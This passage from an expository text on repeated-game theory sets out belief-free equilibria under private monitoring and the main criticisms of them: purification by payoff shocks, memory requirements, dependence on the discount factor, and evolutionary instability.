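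With private monitoring, repeating a one-shot equilibrium is always belief-free, but players can sometimes do better. Suppose Jon's strategy must keep Ida indifferent between helping and not helping. If Jon helps, she gets at least 1 whatever she does, and if he doesn't, she gets at most 0. By mixing the two, he can give her any payoff between 0 and 1. Ely and colleagues show that in the prisoner's dilemma, patient players with nearly perfect signals can achieve every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what they can guarantee themselves.

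In most other games, belief-free equilibria cover only part of this range. In one example, the payoffs are (2, −1) and (−1, 2) in the top row and (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in the bottom row. The only belief-free equilibrium payoff is 1/5 each, however patient the players are, although they would get 1/2 each by alternating between the two top-row outcomes.

### Exact indifference and small disturbances

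The main criticism of equilibria like Ida and Jon's is that they require Jon to help less often after a bad signal, although he is indifferent between helping and not helping after either signal. As in the chain-store game, small private payoff shocks would break this tie. Whatever signal he got, Jon strictly prefers to help if his cost of helping that week is 0.99, and prefers not to if it is 1.01. Ida then has no reason to help.

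In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2008), Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris tested strategies of this type in a version of the game where players see each other's actions. They added small private payoff shocks and found that no equilibrium with one period of memory came close to the original strategies.

Longer memory can solve this problem. A player will react to yesterday's events despite the shocks only if the reward for cooperating today depends slightly on yesterday. The other player must then remember two days tomorrow, someone must remember three days the day after, and so on. Bhaskar and colleagues reported in their 2013 paper on finite memory that the strategies survive the shocks if players can use their entire history. It was still an open question whether long but finite memory is enough. This reply therefore preserves the equilibrium but makes the strategies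 much more complicated, which weakens one of the equilibrium's attractions, that players do not have to keep track of much.

Indifference also depends on the discount factor. The gap of 0.694 between Jon's two probabilities makes Ida indifferent only at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.95 she would strictly prefer always to help, and at 0.85 she would never help. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) requires strategies to be optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. It proves that in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, if the players' signals have independent errors, the only outcome that meets this requirement is the one-shot equilibrium in every period, in which Ida and Jon would never help each other.

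Heller shows in *Instability of belief-free equilibria* that essentially no belief-free equilibrium in games with private monitoring is evolutionarily stable. Suppose a few people in a large population never help. They do as well as everyone else against people who follow Jon's strategy, because that strategy makes its opponents indifferent. They get 0 against one another, while a person who follows Jon's strategy loses about 4.4 in total by helping someone who never helps. Those who never help therefore do better on average and can spread.

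These objections are much weaker against the two-state game. At a discount factor of 0.9, every deviation there leaves the player at least 0.8 worse off, so small payoff shocks do not change anyone's choice. The same strategies also work for every discount factor above 1/2. In Hörner and Lovo's general construction, players likewise have strict incentives as long as everyone follows the equilibrium, and they need to randomize only during punishments. This robustness depends on players seeing one another's actions, so that they can react to a deviation without guessing whether it occurred.
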